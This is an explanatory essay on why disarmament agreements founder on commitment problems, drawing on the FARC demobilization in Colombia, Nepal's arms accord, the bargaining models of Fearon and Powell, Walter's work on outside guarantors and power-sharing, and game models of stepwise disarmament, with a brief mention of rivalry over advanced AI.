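# Credible commitment to disarmament while verification is still incomplete

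## Why disarming leaves a party exposed

In a disarmament agreement, each side agrees to give up some of its means of fighting in exchange for a promise. The sides usually disarm in stages, and evidence that the other side is keeping its word arrives slowly. A party can therefore become too weak to defend itself before it knows whether its opponent has cheated. Political scientists have studied this problem most closely in civil wars, where rebels and governments have to merge into one state, and also in arms control between states.

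The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a guerrilla army that had fought the state for more than fifty years, left itself exposed when it disarmed in 2017. It had signed a peace agreement in November 2016 and gathered its fighters in 26 camps, where United Nations observers stored the guns in containers. By 26 June 2017 the containers held 7,132 weapons, according to the UN Mission in Colombia's *United Nations Mission receives the balance of individual arms from the FARC-EP* (2017). That was every registered individual weapon except the few that the fighters kept to guard the camps until 1 August. In the first half of August, convoys with police and army escorts drove the containers away. As the last of them left, the army moved an average of 350 soldiers near each camp, the United Nations (2017) reported. The soldiers were part of the security guarantees, and the former fighters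 received them well. But they were armed and belonged to the army that the FARC had been fighting, and the people in the camps no longer had any way to stop them if their orders changed.

The government could not be sure that the FARC had fully disarmed, either. The FARC had told the UN about more than 1,000 hidden arms caches, and by 15 September the observers had cleared 750. The government took over the rest, but it could not know how many caches the FARC had left off the list.

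A *commitment problem* exists when a party cannot make its promise believed because it will gain by breaking it once the other side has complied. The *vulnerability window* is the time when a party has given up enough strength to be exposed but does not yet have the protection it is due. Colombia provides a rough measure of this gap. Its new protection service was to include up to 1,200 former FARC members, and 210 had finished training by late September, more than a month after the guns had gone. *Verification* means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is complying. It does not by itself punish or protect anyone. A *guarantor* is an outside party that promises to defend the disarming side or punish whoever breaks the agreement. *Breakout* is a rapid attempt to regain or acquire a banned capability before others can respond, and using undeclared caches would be one way to attempt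 it.

*DDR* stands for disarmament, demobilization and reintegration, the standard sequence for winding up an armed group. The Inter-Agency Working Group on DDR's *Briefing Note for Senior Managers* (2019) defines these terms for UN staff. Disarmament covers collecting, recording and disposing of weapons. Demobilization is the formal discharge of fighters, often after a period in camps. Reintegration takes much longer and involves finding them a civilian status and an income. The note also lists the conditions a DDR programme needs before it can work: a signed ceasefire or peace agreement, willing parties, trust in the peace process and a minimum guarantee of security. Trust and security must therefore exist before the programme starts, but handing in weapons puts both in doubt.

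### Information, commitment and enforcement

Arguments about disarmament often mix up three questions: whether the other side is complying now (information), whether it will keep complying once its partner is weak (commitment), and who will act if it does not (enforcement).

In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight when some bargain would nearly always leave both better off. One answer is that states have private knowledge of their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. The other is that they may be unable to commit to a bargain both prefer. Powell (2006) isolates the second answer by assuming that states have complete information and asking why they might still fight.

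Even if the former fighters in the Colombian camps knew about every barracks and every order the army had issued, they could confirm only that the government had complied so far. That would be weak evidence of what it would do next year, because an opponent planning to strike would also behave well until the guns were gone. Even a sincere promise can fail, since a later government may want something else. Inspectors in 2017 could not have verified the policy of Colombia's present government, the third to inherit the agreement, whose president took office nine years later. Its foreign minister told the Security Council in October 2026 that the figures do not support treating the accord as a model for others, but added that carrying it out remains a commitment, according to the Associated Press' *Colombia's new government* (2026).

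Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the research institute RAND, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who expects to gain more from cheating than he will lose from the consequences. He returned to the point in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", which Roberts (2001) re-examined in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Ikle distinguished restorative measures, by which the injured state returns to the military position it would have held without the agreement, from punitive ones that go further. Restoration alone is a poor deterrent because a cheater who escapes notice comes out ahead, and one who gets caught is back where he started, or as Ikle put it, "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punishment deters better, but it requires the injured state to spend more on defence and face a sharper arms competition,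 and the cheater may bet that it will not do so.

Other states may be even less willing to respond to a violation. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, and East Asian states showed little interest in doing the same with Iraq. He adds that governments may find it more convenient to dispute the evidence of a violation than to act on it.

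Ikle was writing about states, which can respond with armies and budgets. A guerrilla force that has handed in its rifles cannot restore the old balance or punish anyone, so enforcement has to come from outside. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, sets three conditions for a credible outside guarantee. The guarantor must have its own interest in keeping the promise. It must be willing to use force and have enough of it to punish whichever side cheats. It must also show resolve in advance, for instance by stationing troops where an attack would draw them in, as Britain did in Zimbabwe. Armed groups seem to understand the need for such a guarantee. The UNITA rebels in Angola, for example, refused to start demobilizing until a UN force of 12,000 was in place.

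The UN mission in Colombia verified compliance but was not a guarantor of this kind. Its successor has continued verifying, and by late September 2026 the UN had confirmed 501 killings of former FARC fighters since the agreement, according to Blu Radio's *ONU pide fortalecer la implementación del acuerdo de paz* (2026). Colombia's human rights ombudsman counts 521 and holds drug traffickers and rebels who left the peace process mainly responsible, as reported in Folha de Pernambuco's *Mais de 500 ex-guerrilheiros signatários do acordo de paz na Colômbia* (2026). The worst danger therefore came from armed groups outside the agreement, and the promise of protection fell short. Outside attention also fades. The mission began 2026 with 200 fewer staff and 17 per cent less money, according to the United Nations' *Colombia Must Protect Former Combatants and Speed Rural Reform* (2026). In October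 the Security Council extended the mission for a year but narrowed its work to reintegration and security guarantees, according to Xinhua's *Security Council renews mandate of UN Verification Mission in Colombia* (2026).

Information still has value, but how much depends on what the party receiving it can still do. Most states that make peace keep their forces behind their own borders, and Walter points out that a state with strong defences would be no worse off after a surprise attack than it was before the settlement. Such a state could use an hour's warning to man its defences, while people in a camp with no weapons could use it mainly to flee.

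### What each kind of agreement leaves to fall back on

People use "disarmament" loosely for agreements that differ a good deal in how exposed they leave the weaker side.

Arms limitation caps a capability but leaves each side with part of its forces and the trained people and factories behind them, so a state that discovers cheating can rebuild. Walter notes that even the force cuts that peace treaties impose do not leave states defenceless. But the same capacity that lets one side recover also lets the other break out. Roberts stresses that in chemical, biological and conventional arms, much of this latent capacity is in civilian industry, where permitted and forbidden work can look alike.

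Disarmament in the strict sense destroys the capability to fight. In October 2017 the UN Verification Mission in Colombia (2017) delivered 69,034 kilograms of material to the government, all that remained of the stored FARC arms and ammunition. A group that has gone this far could in principle buy new rifles, but it would need money, secrecy and a chain of command, and demobilization has dissolved the chain of command. The group would have to rely on outside help or on weapons it was supposed to have declared.

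Storing weapons is a middle course between limiting them and destroying them. Under Nepal's 2006 arms accord, the Maoist rebels agreed to confine their fighters to camps in seven areas and lock up their weapons under UN monitoring, while keeping the keys, according to Daily News' *Arms accord a strong start for Nepal's peace process* (2006). The national army agreed to store an equivalent number of its own weapons under the same monitors, according to UN News' *UN starts registering Nepalese army weapons under latest phase of peace deal*. Either side could retrieve its weapons, but it would be hard to do so without the monitors noticing. Storing equal numbers does not make the two sides equally strong, because a side with a larger arsenal keeps the surplus.

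A handover passes weapons, territory or the power to decide to another body, such as a unified army or a new government. The assets still exist, and if the opponent captures that body, it may use them against the party that gave them up. Walter (1997), in *Designing Transitions from Violent Civil War*, describes a double commitment problem. Neither side can convince the other that it will refrain from a surprise attack during demobilization or that it will share power honestly afterwards. New institutions do little to reassure either side at first, because former partisans staff them and no one has tested them. A party's only fallback is a say in the body that received the assets, so Walter recommends dividing key government posts between the factions in a form of "mutual hostage taking". The FARC obtained something weaker, guaranteed representation in Congress for eight years.

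Civil-war settlements usually require disarmament and handover together, while most treaties between states only limit arms. Successful inspections under an arms-limitation treaty are therefore weak evidence that inspections would be enough for a rebel army to disarm completely.

### The trust bottleneck

The natural remedy is for each side to disarm in small steps, checking the other's step before taking the next. This helps up to a point, but the agreement then tends to stall at a *trust bottleneck*, where the next step requires more confidence than verification has yet produced.

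Disarmament steps that carry little risk are weak evidence of sincerity. Suppose a government thinks it equally likely that the rebels are sincere or treacherous. Sincere rebels will certainly hand in their first batch of old rifles, but treacherous ones might do so nine times in ten, because the loss barely weakens them. Seeing the rifles arrive should raise the government's confidence that the rebels are sincere only from 50 to about 53 per cent. If treacherous rebels would take a later step that left them defenceless only one time in five, seeing that step would raise confidence from 53 to about 85 per cent. But the rebels want the same assurance about the government before they take the dangerous step, and the government is withholding its own risky concessions until they do.

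Even a small risk can be enough to stop parties from disarming. Walter remarks that a disarmament plan that is 95 per cent free of risk may look fine on paper and still be unacceptable to the groups that have to live through it. If peace is worth one unit more than continued war, a plan with a 5 per cent chance of destruction is worth accepting only when destruction is less than 19 units worse than continued war. Leaders who expect to die with their followers may well think destruction is worse than that. Walter's deeper objection is that the parties can postpone disarmament or do it in small steps but cannot avoid it, so at some point a group will no longer be able to defend itself alone. If both sides know when that point will come, an opponent only has to wait until the group reaches it.

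She may be too pessimistic about what the early steps can do. They reveal whether a party is unwilling to make even minor concessions, and they help both sides learn to interpret each other's conduct. The United Nations found that of the 142 incidents in Colombia that fell within the monitors' remit, 78 came from misunderstandings or poor coordination and only 10 were serious violations. Exposed groups are liable to treat even the smallest breach as the start of an attack, so it is important to distinguish accidents from deliberate betrayal.

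The FARC also moved quickly through the most dangerous period. By 16 June 2017 the observers held 60 per cent of the weapons, according to the UN Mission in Colombia's *Balance of laying down of weapons process by FARC-EP to June 16* (2017). Eleven days later they had finished storing the arms brought into the camps, though the original deadline had been 29 May. Disarming quickly shortens the period of vulnerability without adding any proof, so it suits parties who have already decided to take the risk. Many parties never make that decision. The International Peace Academy, which worked with Stanford University to study sixteen peace agreements from 1980 to 1997, describes the period just after signing as arguably the most dangerous, and as the time when most agreements fail.

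### Kinds of evidence

The same question now arises with advanced AI. A state that holds back its own development must worry that a rival is continuing in secret and could get too far ahead to be punished. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two causes of war to the period before one state builds artificial superintelligence, and concludes that the inability to commit is the more worrying cause.

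The evidence on how parties get through the window comes in several kinds, none of them sufficient alone:

- Bargaining models work out when a promise is worth believing, given what each side stands to gain. They cannot tell us how often real parties are in that position.
- Laboratory experiments can change one condition at a time and watch what people do, though the players risk small sums of money rather than their lives.
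- Statistical studies of civil wars compare many settlements with and without outside guarantees. Guarantors choose where to go, however, and may prefer the easier cases.
- Case studies of armed groups and states follow the order of events closely enough to see what the parties feared and why they went ahead or stopped. The cases are few, and each has several possible explanations.
- Proposals and technical tests for limits on AI can establish what an inspector could detect. Whether a government would stake its security on the result is a question about commitment and enforcement, and for that the older evidence is still the best available.

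## Bargaining models: why a promise made before disarmament is not believed

Suppose a government and a rebel army are fighting over a prize worth 100, such as control of the state and its revenues. War costs each side 10. The rebels would win half the time with their weapons and one time in ten after handing them in. In this invented example, a deal that would benefit both sides can fail even when each knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants.

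The expected value of fighting is the chance of winning multiplied by the value of the prize, minus the cost of war. If armed rebels and the government each have an even chance of winning a prize worth 100, and war costs each side 10, each can expect 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from fighting. Together they expect only 80, because war wastes 20. Any peaceful split that gave the rebels between 40 and 60 would therefore leave neither side worse off than fighting. Fearon called this set of deals the bargaining range, and proved that it exists whenever war is costly, the prize is divisible and leaders do not like gambling for its own sake. The puzzle is why the parties sometimes fight even though such deals exist.

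In this example, disarmament moves the range:

| | Rebels armed | Rebels disarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Rebels' chance of winning | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Value of fighting to the rebels | 40 | 0 |
| Value of fighting to the government | 40 | 80 |
| Rebel shares that both sides would accept | 40 to 60 | 0 to 20 |

The two ranges do not overlap, so no share is both large enough to persuade the rebels to disarm and small enough for the government to honour afterwards. Suppose the government promises the rebels 50 and they disarm. It can then cut their share to 0, because they would also get 0 by returning to war. The rebels expect this, so they fight now for an expected 40. Each side gets 40, and the war wastes the remaining 20. The government would also have been better off with an even split, but it cannot make its promise credible because it would be stronger once the rebels disarmed.

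Nobody in this example lies or misjudges anything, and the government never has to attack. Fearon makes the same point about *preventive war*, which a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger. In his model, the declining state fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime more than it fears an invasion. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army partly because a stronger Russia could press its interests in the Balkans at Austria's expense. Russia might have promised restraint, but once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to accept whatever it did. Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland in 1939, largely because its leaders expected him to use the advantage to demand more.

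People who deal with each other repeatedly can often keep promises without a court, because a cheat loses future business. Fearon uses the example of two gunslingers to explain why this may fail here. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to share a town, the threat of retaliation can't deter that shot, because the victim would be dead. A disarmed party is in much the same position if the first betrayal destroys it.

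### How large a shift is too large

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out a condition that covers preventive war, surprise attack and bargaining over strategic territory. Two parties are dividing a stream of benefits with a total value of B. At time t, each could secure a certain amount by fighting, M₁(t) for party 1 and M₂(t) for party 2. Party 1 is about to become stronger. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight both parties give to the next period compared with this one. Bargaining breaks down if

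δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left side is how much more party 1 will be able to take by force in the next period. The right side is how much fighting would destroy, which is the total minus what the two parties could get by fighting. War therefore follows when the shift in power is larger than the loss from fighting. Party 1 can offer everything available today, but tomorrow it will not accept less than it could then win by force. If that leaves party 2 with less in total than it can get by fighting now, party 2 fights.

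In the example, the government is party 1. If the future counts as much as the present (δ = 1), the left side is 80 − 40 = 40 and the right side is 100 − 80 = 20, so the condition holds. It holds however well the rebels negotiate. Earlier, the government dictated the final terms and left them with 0, but even the best negotiators could get no more than 20 after disarming, half of what they can expect from fighting now, because the government could win 80 by force.

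Peace would be easier to reach if disarmament shifted less power to the government. If the disarmed rebels still had a 30 per cent chance of winning, the government could expect 60 from war and might leave them 40. A more destructive war would also help, because peace would save more. If fighting cost each side 20, the savings would equal the shift. Peace is possible in both cases but not certain, because a government that dictates terms would still offer the rebels too little.

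The stronger side can also reduce the shift in relative strength. Fearon notes that a rising state may have reason to give away some of its new strength to avoid being attacked, and that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. A government that wanted a settlement could likewise cut its own army as the rebels disarmed. Because relative strength is what matters in the model, collecting weapons from only one side makes the shift larger than it needs to be.

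The speed of the shift in power also affects whether states fight. Powell discusses an unpublished model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that also makes its owner stronger. If each small concession shifts power only a little, they never fight, because the state making concessions always gets terms as good as it could expect from war. A concession that causes a sudden jump in power, such as handing over a mountain pass, can lead to war. Powell shows that if war destroys a fixed share of the prize, only a fairly large jump can cause war.

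The parties could avoid the shift by making peace and keeping their weapons, but armies are expensive. If the government and rebels split the prize equally and each spends more than 10 on guarding its half, both end up with less than the 40 they would expect from war. Powell treats this as a separate route to war, in which the cost of permanently deterring an enemy exceeds the expected cost of trying to eliminate it. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the endless expense of deterring the Soviet Union might force the United States to consider starting a war at the best moment.

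### Could something else explain the failure?

Some prizes seem impossible to share. A country can have only one government, and Ikle argued that where the two sides cannot live apart, one of them has to get all or nearly all of it. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars, because parties can add money or other issues to a deal, take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families.

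Powell treats indivisibility as a commitment problem. If the prize of 100 could not be split, the government and the rebels could toss a fair coin for it. Each would expect 50, which is better than the 40 they would get from war. But the loser would still be armed, and nothing would make it accept 0 when it could fight for 40. The logic is convincing, but it leaves out how people feel about the prize. Followers who consider a city sacred, for example, may never let their leader toss a coin for it.

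Private information is a stronger rival explanation. If the government and the rebels each believed they had a 70 per cent chance of winning, each would expect 60 from war, and no division of 100 could satisfy both. They cannot settle the disagreement by sharing what they know, because each gains from exaggerating its strength, and revealing a battle plan may ruin it. But fighting reveals much of this information. Powell quotes Fearon's observation that after a few years both sides in an insurgency usually understand each other's strength and tactics well. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, which is hard to explain by private information alone. Learning more about an opponent can even make war more likely. In 1939 Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

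Disarmament can also bring uncertainty back. After ten years of war, rebels may know an army's strength well and still not know whether its commanders will obey a new president. That would add an information problem to the commitment problem, and Fearon expects the two to make each other worse.

The models above also treat each side as a single person, but leaders have rivals at home. Powell describes a faction that controls most of its country's resources while in power and must leave the rest to its opponents. Suppose the leader of the government gets 80 per cent of his side's share while in office and 20 per cent if he loses office. An equal peace gives his side 50. If signing it leaves him with an even chance of staying in power, peace is worth 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25 to him. If war would keep him in office, he can expect 80 per cent of the 40 his side expects from fighting, or 32. He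 therefore chooses war, although his side as a whole would gain 10 from peace. His rivals could promise to make up the difference, but once in power they would have no reason to keep that promise.

This is still a commitment problem, but it arises within one of the parties, so a foreign inspector or a treaty clause may be unable to address it.

*War Is in the Error Term* objects more broadly that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular dispute ended in fighting is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon accepts that the absence of a world government is constant and cannot by itself explain why one bargain fails and another succeeds. He replies that the models identify factors that do vary, such as the size of the shift in power and the cost of war. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it does not make prediction easy. Nobody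 can observe M₁ or M₂ directly, and a scholar who knows that war broke out can always conclude that the shift must have been large.

### Why civil wars are harder to settle

Fearon applied the argument to conflict within states in a 1993 manuscript, "Ethnic War as a Commitment Problem", and a 1998 chapter, "Commitment Problems and the Spread of Ethnic Conflict". He considers a newly independent state with an ethnic majority and a minority. The state's army and police are still weak, so the minority has a better chance of breaking away now than later. The majority can promise to respect minority rights, and may well mean it, but once it controls a working state, the minority will have no way to hold it to the promise. The minority may therefore fight at independence even if no one has yet mistreated it. No one disarms in this model, but the growth of the state shifts power in the same way.

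Lake and Rothchild (1996), in *Containing Fear*, build on Fearon's manuscript and stress that groups look ahead. A state that seems strong today may not reassure a minority that expects it to weaken or change hands, and groups that start arming for that future can bring it about. *Credible Power Sharing Agreements*, a formal study of new democracies, describes a similar problem with elections. The majority may cooperate until the vote and turn repressive once it controls the army and police, so the minority may rebel or try to secede first. But ethnic division does not make war inevitable. Lake and Rothchild cite Czechoslovakia, which split peacefully.

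Walter applied the argument to how civil wars end. Only a fifth of them ended in negotiated settlements between 1940 and 1990, compared with more than half of wars between states. She argued that the rates differ because states keep their armies after making peace, while the parties to a civil war have to merge or dissolve theirs.

Two states that distrust each other can make peace safer by building defences, finding allies, creating buffer zones, watching each other's forces, or making trade depend on good behaviour. If the peace fails, they may be better prepared for war than before, because they have had time to rest and rearm. But a rebel group that joins a united country gives up its territory and its separate army, and Walter notes that even states that surrender unconditionally rarely have to give up that much.

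Walter considers three ways the parties might make the transition safer on their own. They might merge their forces step by step. They might rely on different strengths to balance each other, for example if one side has the better army and the other has more popular support. Or they might stay armed until both have real control over the new government and its forces. She gives three reasons why none of these is enough.

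Every disarmament plan eventually takes each group past the point where it can defend itself alone. In the example, the rebels reach that point when their chance of winning falls below 30 per cent, because a promise of 40 is not credible below that level. Knowing this, they may refuse to start disarming or stop at the first sign of cheating.

Her second reason is that groups may reject even a plan that is 95 per cent safe. If such a plan offers the rebels in the example 40, it is worth at most 38 to them (95 per cent of 40), because betrayal would leave them with nothing or worse. They can expect more than that from fighting, so they should refuse. A higher offer could make the risk worthwhile, but it may not persuade leaders who expect a massacre.

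Third, new institutions cannot yet protect a group that disarms. The people who design them often have no experience of opposition parties or peaceful changes of government. A court or police force staffed by former enemies may become neutral in time, but a group that has just disarmed needs protection straight away.

Two settlements in Walter's study, Colombia's in 1958 and Yemen's in 1970, lasted without an outside guarantee. The parties in both countries had no organized armies of their own to dissolve. The Colombian parties had fought mainly through small bands of armed peasants, and the Yemeni royalists had to negotiate with tribal leaders for fighters before each large operation. Walter worked out this explanation after seeing the results, but it fits her theory well.

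Wars of secession fit this explanation badly. If the main obstacle to settlement were losing one's army, these wars should be easier to settle, because each side could keep its forces on its own side of a new border. Walter found that they were no easier. She suggests that governments refuse to give up territory for fear of looking weak to other enemies. If she is right, something besides the fear of disarming blocks many settlements.

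### What a guarantor has to do

An outside guarantor can make the government's promise believable by making betrayal expensive. Suppose the government has promised the rebels 40. If it keeps its word, it has 60. If it breaks its word after they disarm, it takes the whole 100, but with probability q the guarantor imposes a penalty of F. On average, then, cheating brings it 100 − qF. The government will keep the promise if

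60 ≥ 100 − qF, which means qF ≥ 40.

A promised share is safe only if the expected penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the share. The rebels can expect 40 from fighting, so they will not accept a smaller share, and the expected penalty must be at least 40. If the guarantor is certain to act, a penalty of 40 is enough, but if it will act only one time in five, the penalty must be 200, twice the value of the prize. The government benefits from this threat because it can then keep 60 in peace instead of 40 through war.

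The probability q depends on how likely it is that someone detects the violation and that the guarantor then responds. If inspectors catch nine violations in ten and the guarantor responds to half of those, q is 0.45 and F has to be about 89. Perfect inspection would lower the required F only to 80. If the guarantor never responds, the rebels are unprotected even with perfect inspection.

Walter's three conditions for a credible guarantor fit this formula. A guarantor with its own interest in the outcome, such as an investment, an alliance or an old colonial tie, is more likely to respond, which raises q. Enough military force to punish either side raises F. Visible resolve shows the parties what q is, because a government can ignore a private intention to intervene but will notice foreign troops next to the rebels' camps. The troops can also protect the rebels directly, and if they restore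 the rebels' chance of surviving an attack to its level before they disarmed, the government gains little by attacking.

But the same interest can make a guarantor biased. An ally of the government may punish every rebel violation and overlook the government's own. If it would act against the government only one time in ten, F would have to be 400. If the guarantor is an ally of the rebels, the government has to worry that the rebels will break the agreement and rely on their ally to protect them. A completely neutral guarantor may have no reason to risk its soldiers for either side. Walter puts self-interest first among her conditions but explains less about how to stop an interested guarantor from favouring its friends. She also recognizes that no guarantee can end a war if the parties still prefer fighting to any available settlement.

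Guarantors also leave eventually, and in the model the government can honour the agreement until the last foreign soldier has gone and then cut the rebels' share to 0. Rebels who disarmed because they trusted the guarantor are then worse off than if it had never come, since they gave up a war worth 40 to them. This is one way to explain Lake and Rothchild's warning that an intervention the parties expect to fade may be worse than none. Walter reports that fighting soon resumed in Laos and Vietnam when foreign forces withdrew after the 1973 settlements. A temporary guarantor can therefore succeed only if something else protects the weaker side by the time the troops leave.

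### Can power-sharing replace force?

A share of power in the new state is the most obvious possible substitute for outside force. In the six guaranteed settlements that Walter studied, the parties needed less outside force when the agreement left each side stronger. The guarantee that helped end Sudan's civil war in 1972 was little more than a personal promise by the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie. But the agreement gave the south its own government and tax revenue, and divided the army's southern command equally between northerners and southerners. Lebanon's 1958 settlement offered little beyond a four-member coalition cabinet, and about 14,000 American troops backed it.

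The Sudanese rebels' chance of winning never fell to the 10 per cent in the example, because many of them still had weapons and officers inside the national army. Power-sharing of this kind works by making disarmament less complete. It also leaves both sides better able to return to war, which may worry a government more than it reassures the rebels.

In Nigeria's civil war, the government offered the Ibo side an amnesty, a fair share of federal jobs and mostly Ibo police in Ibo areas. The Ibo side feared a massacre, and political concessions without armed protection did not persuade it. There was no outside guarantor, and the talks failed. In *Committing to Peace* (2002), Walter concludes that settlements need both power-sharing and a third party willing to enforce or verify demobilization. Six successes and a few failures cannot show how much of one would make up for a lack of the other,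 especially as the negotiators chose the two together. Governments also tend to share power where they already expect trouble. After allowing for this, the statistical study *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* still finds that power-sharing reduces civil conflict.

The kind of power matters as well. Robert Mugabe led one of the rebel movements in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. In 1977 he said he would rather have the rebels control the army, even if the white leader Ian Smith held every seat in parliament, than have a majority in parliament while Smith kept the army.

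## Game models of disarming in small steps

In the bargaining models, disarmament fails because it shifts too much power before the weaker side has anything to rely on. An obvious remedy is to disarm in small steps. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated this in 1960 with two parties who each agree to give the Red Cross a million dollars if the other does. If one pays first, the other can keep its money, so neither wants to start. If they instead take turns making many small payments, each risks only one payment at a time, because it can stop as soon as the other does. Neither has much reason to cheat, since skipping a payment would save a little money but end the rest of the deal.

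### The last-step problem

Suppose each party makes ten payments of $100,000, and the second party pays last. When its tenth payment is due, the first party has already paid everything it promised, so the second gains nothing by paying. The first party can foresee this, so it has no reason to make its own tenth payment. That removes the second party's reason to make its ninth. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, rules out every earlier payment. Splitting the money into a thousand payments doesn't help, because one of them is still the last.

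The argument depends on three conditions: the parties know which step is last, that step leaves the party taking it worse off, and the other side has no way left to punish a refusal. Each model below relaxes at least one of these conditions.

### Taking turns to give up options

In *Disarmament Games* (Deng and Conitzer, 2017), two players take turns permanently giving up possible actions, in full view of each other. When one declines to give up any more, disarmament ends and they play the game with the actions that remain.

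A player's *security level* is the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever its opponent does. Deng and Conitzer proved that a sequence of disarmament steps can work if and only if, at every step, the player whose turn it is has a payoff from finishing the sequence at least as high as its security level if it stops.

Their first example extends the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Here they have a third option, called Painful. The game looks the same from both sides, so the table shows only what one player, Row, gets against the other, Column:

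| Row's choice | If Column cooperates | If Column defects | If Column plays Painful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Painful | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Without disarmament, both players defect and get 1. If Row gives up Defect, Column still has it and would use it. Row's best reply is then Painful, which gives Row 0.5 instead of 0. If they stopped here, both would get 0.5. But if Column then gives up Defect too, Cooperate becomes the best choice for both, and each gets 3. Neither gains by stopping early, since Row would get only 1 by stopping at the start and Column only 0.5 by stopping halfway through.

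Row is vulnerable partway through the plan, but Painful prevents Column from defecting against a cooperating Row to collect 4. Without Painful, the plan would fail because Column would keep Defect. A real party might do something similar by giving up the weapons it could attack with while keeping those that make attacking it painful for the attacker.

A good sequence of disarmament steps may be hard to find. Deng and Conitzer showed that deciding whether any sequence leads to a given outcome is NP-complete, even with a limit of three steps, so no known method stays fast for every large game.

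### Making the end uncertain

The ordinary prisoner's dilemma has no Painful option, so giving up Defect outright fails. Deng and Conitzer therefore let each player lower its maximum probability of defecting. They note that this probability can also represent a quantity, such as the share of its resources a player can devote to an action. A cap of 100 per cent then means a full arsenal and a cap of 0 means none.

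If a player's own cap is p and its opponent's is q, and both defect as much as they can, the player's payoff is 3 + p − 3q. Each unit of its own arsenal raises that payoff by 1, and each unit of the opponent's lowers it by 3. Both players therefore gain from disarming together, but each would prefer to keep its own weapons, and the last-step problem prevents any plan with a known end from working.

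Deng and Conitzer get around this by tossing a biased coin after every step. With probability δ the process stops and the players use what they have left. (In Powell's condition for war, δ stood for the weight on the future; here it is the chance of stopping.) Otherwise, the next player multiplies its cap by a factor k, which is less than 1. Nobody ever knows that a step is the last. The plan holds if

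δ ≤ 2/3 and k ≥ 1/(3(1 − δ)).

The second condition compares what a player loses by taking a step with what it can expect to gain. Suppose both caps were at x and the first player has just cut its own to kx. If the second player follows, it loses (1 − k)x. With probability 1 − δ, the first player then cuts again, from kx to k²x, and the second gains 3k(1 − k)x. Following is therefore worthwhile if 3k(1 − δ) is at least 1, which is the condition above. At δ = 2/3, k would have to be 1, which would mean no cut at all, so the chance of stopping must be below 2/3.

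With δ = 0.1, k can be as low as 0.37, so each step can cut a player's cap to about 37 per cent of its previous level. The table shows what each would get if the process stopped at that point:

| Last step taken | First mover's cap | Second mover's cap | First mover gets | Second mover gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First mover cuts | 37% | 100% | 0.37 | 2.89 |
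| Second mover cuts | 37% | 37% | 2.26 | 2.26 |
| First mover cuts again | 14% | 37% | 2.03 | 2.96 |
| Second mover cuts again | 14% | 14% | 2.73 | 2.73 |

On average, the first mover ends up with about 2.5 and the second with about 2.9, both well above the 1 that each started with. But the first mover has a one-in-ten chance of being left with only 0.37 after its first cut. It accepts this remaining window of vulnerability because the odds are good.

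Smaller steps would reduce this risk. If each player cut its cap by only a tenth, a first mover stranded after one step would still get 0.90. But the process lasts ten steps on average, after which each side would still have 59 per cent of its arsenal, compared with less than 1 per cent under the largest permitted cuts. Very small steps are therefore useful only if the process is unlikely to break down for a long time.

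The temptation to cheat also limits how far disarmament can go. Deng and Conitzer raise the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 4 to 12. If both caps are at one half, each of the four possible outcomes is equally likely, and a player expects (3 + 12 + 0 + 1)/4 = 4. Full disarmament would bring only 3, so whoever has the next turn will stop disarming. The players can't jump past this region either, because a deep cut by one gives the other an even better chance to exploit it. They can still reach the halfway point by lowering the caps from 100 per cent to 73, then 63, then 58 and so on towards 50. Neither gains by stopping early, and both end up with a payoff close to 4.

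That partial result is better than full disarmament only on average. One time in four, a player gets 0 while its opponent gets 12. If 0 stands for a massacre, few leaders would accept the gamble, and the payoff for that outcome should be far lower.

Deng and Conitzer also prove a general result that covers these examples. If players can reduce their options by fractions, they can reach or improve on any pair of payoffs that is possible in the game and gives each player more than it could guarantee itself at the start.

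### Giving up weapons

A state that disarms usually destroys a weapon, which rules out every plan that would have used it. Deng and Conitzer rebuilt the model around this in *Disarmament Games with Resources* (2018). In their first example, each player has two weapons, x and y. Using x adds 1 to its owner's payoff and subtracts 2 from the enemy's. Using y only subtracts 2 from the enemy's. Without disarmament, the best stable outcome is for both players to use only x, which gives each a payoff of −1.

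Three steps can bring them both to 0. The first player destroys x, the second destroys both x and y, and the first then destroys y. If the second player refuses its step and uses x, the first can answer with y, leaving the second with 1 − 2 = −1. The first player has no reason to refuse the last step, because y never brought its owner any profit except as a deterrent, and once the second player has disarmed there is nothing to deter. This suggests that real negotiations should start with the weapons that make attacking worthwhile and end with those useful only for retaliation, though many real weapons serve both purposes.

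Without y, one indivisible weapon each, x, is enough to block disarmament. Once the first player destroys its x, the second gets 1 by keeping its own and 0 by destroying it. If x can be divided, each player can instead destroy half of what it has left at every turn. Both start at −1. The first mover drops to −1.5 after its first cut, and both are at −0.5 once the second follows. In the next round the first mover drops to −0.75, and then both are at −0.25. The first mover's largest loss halves with each round.

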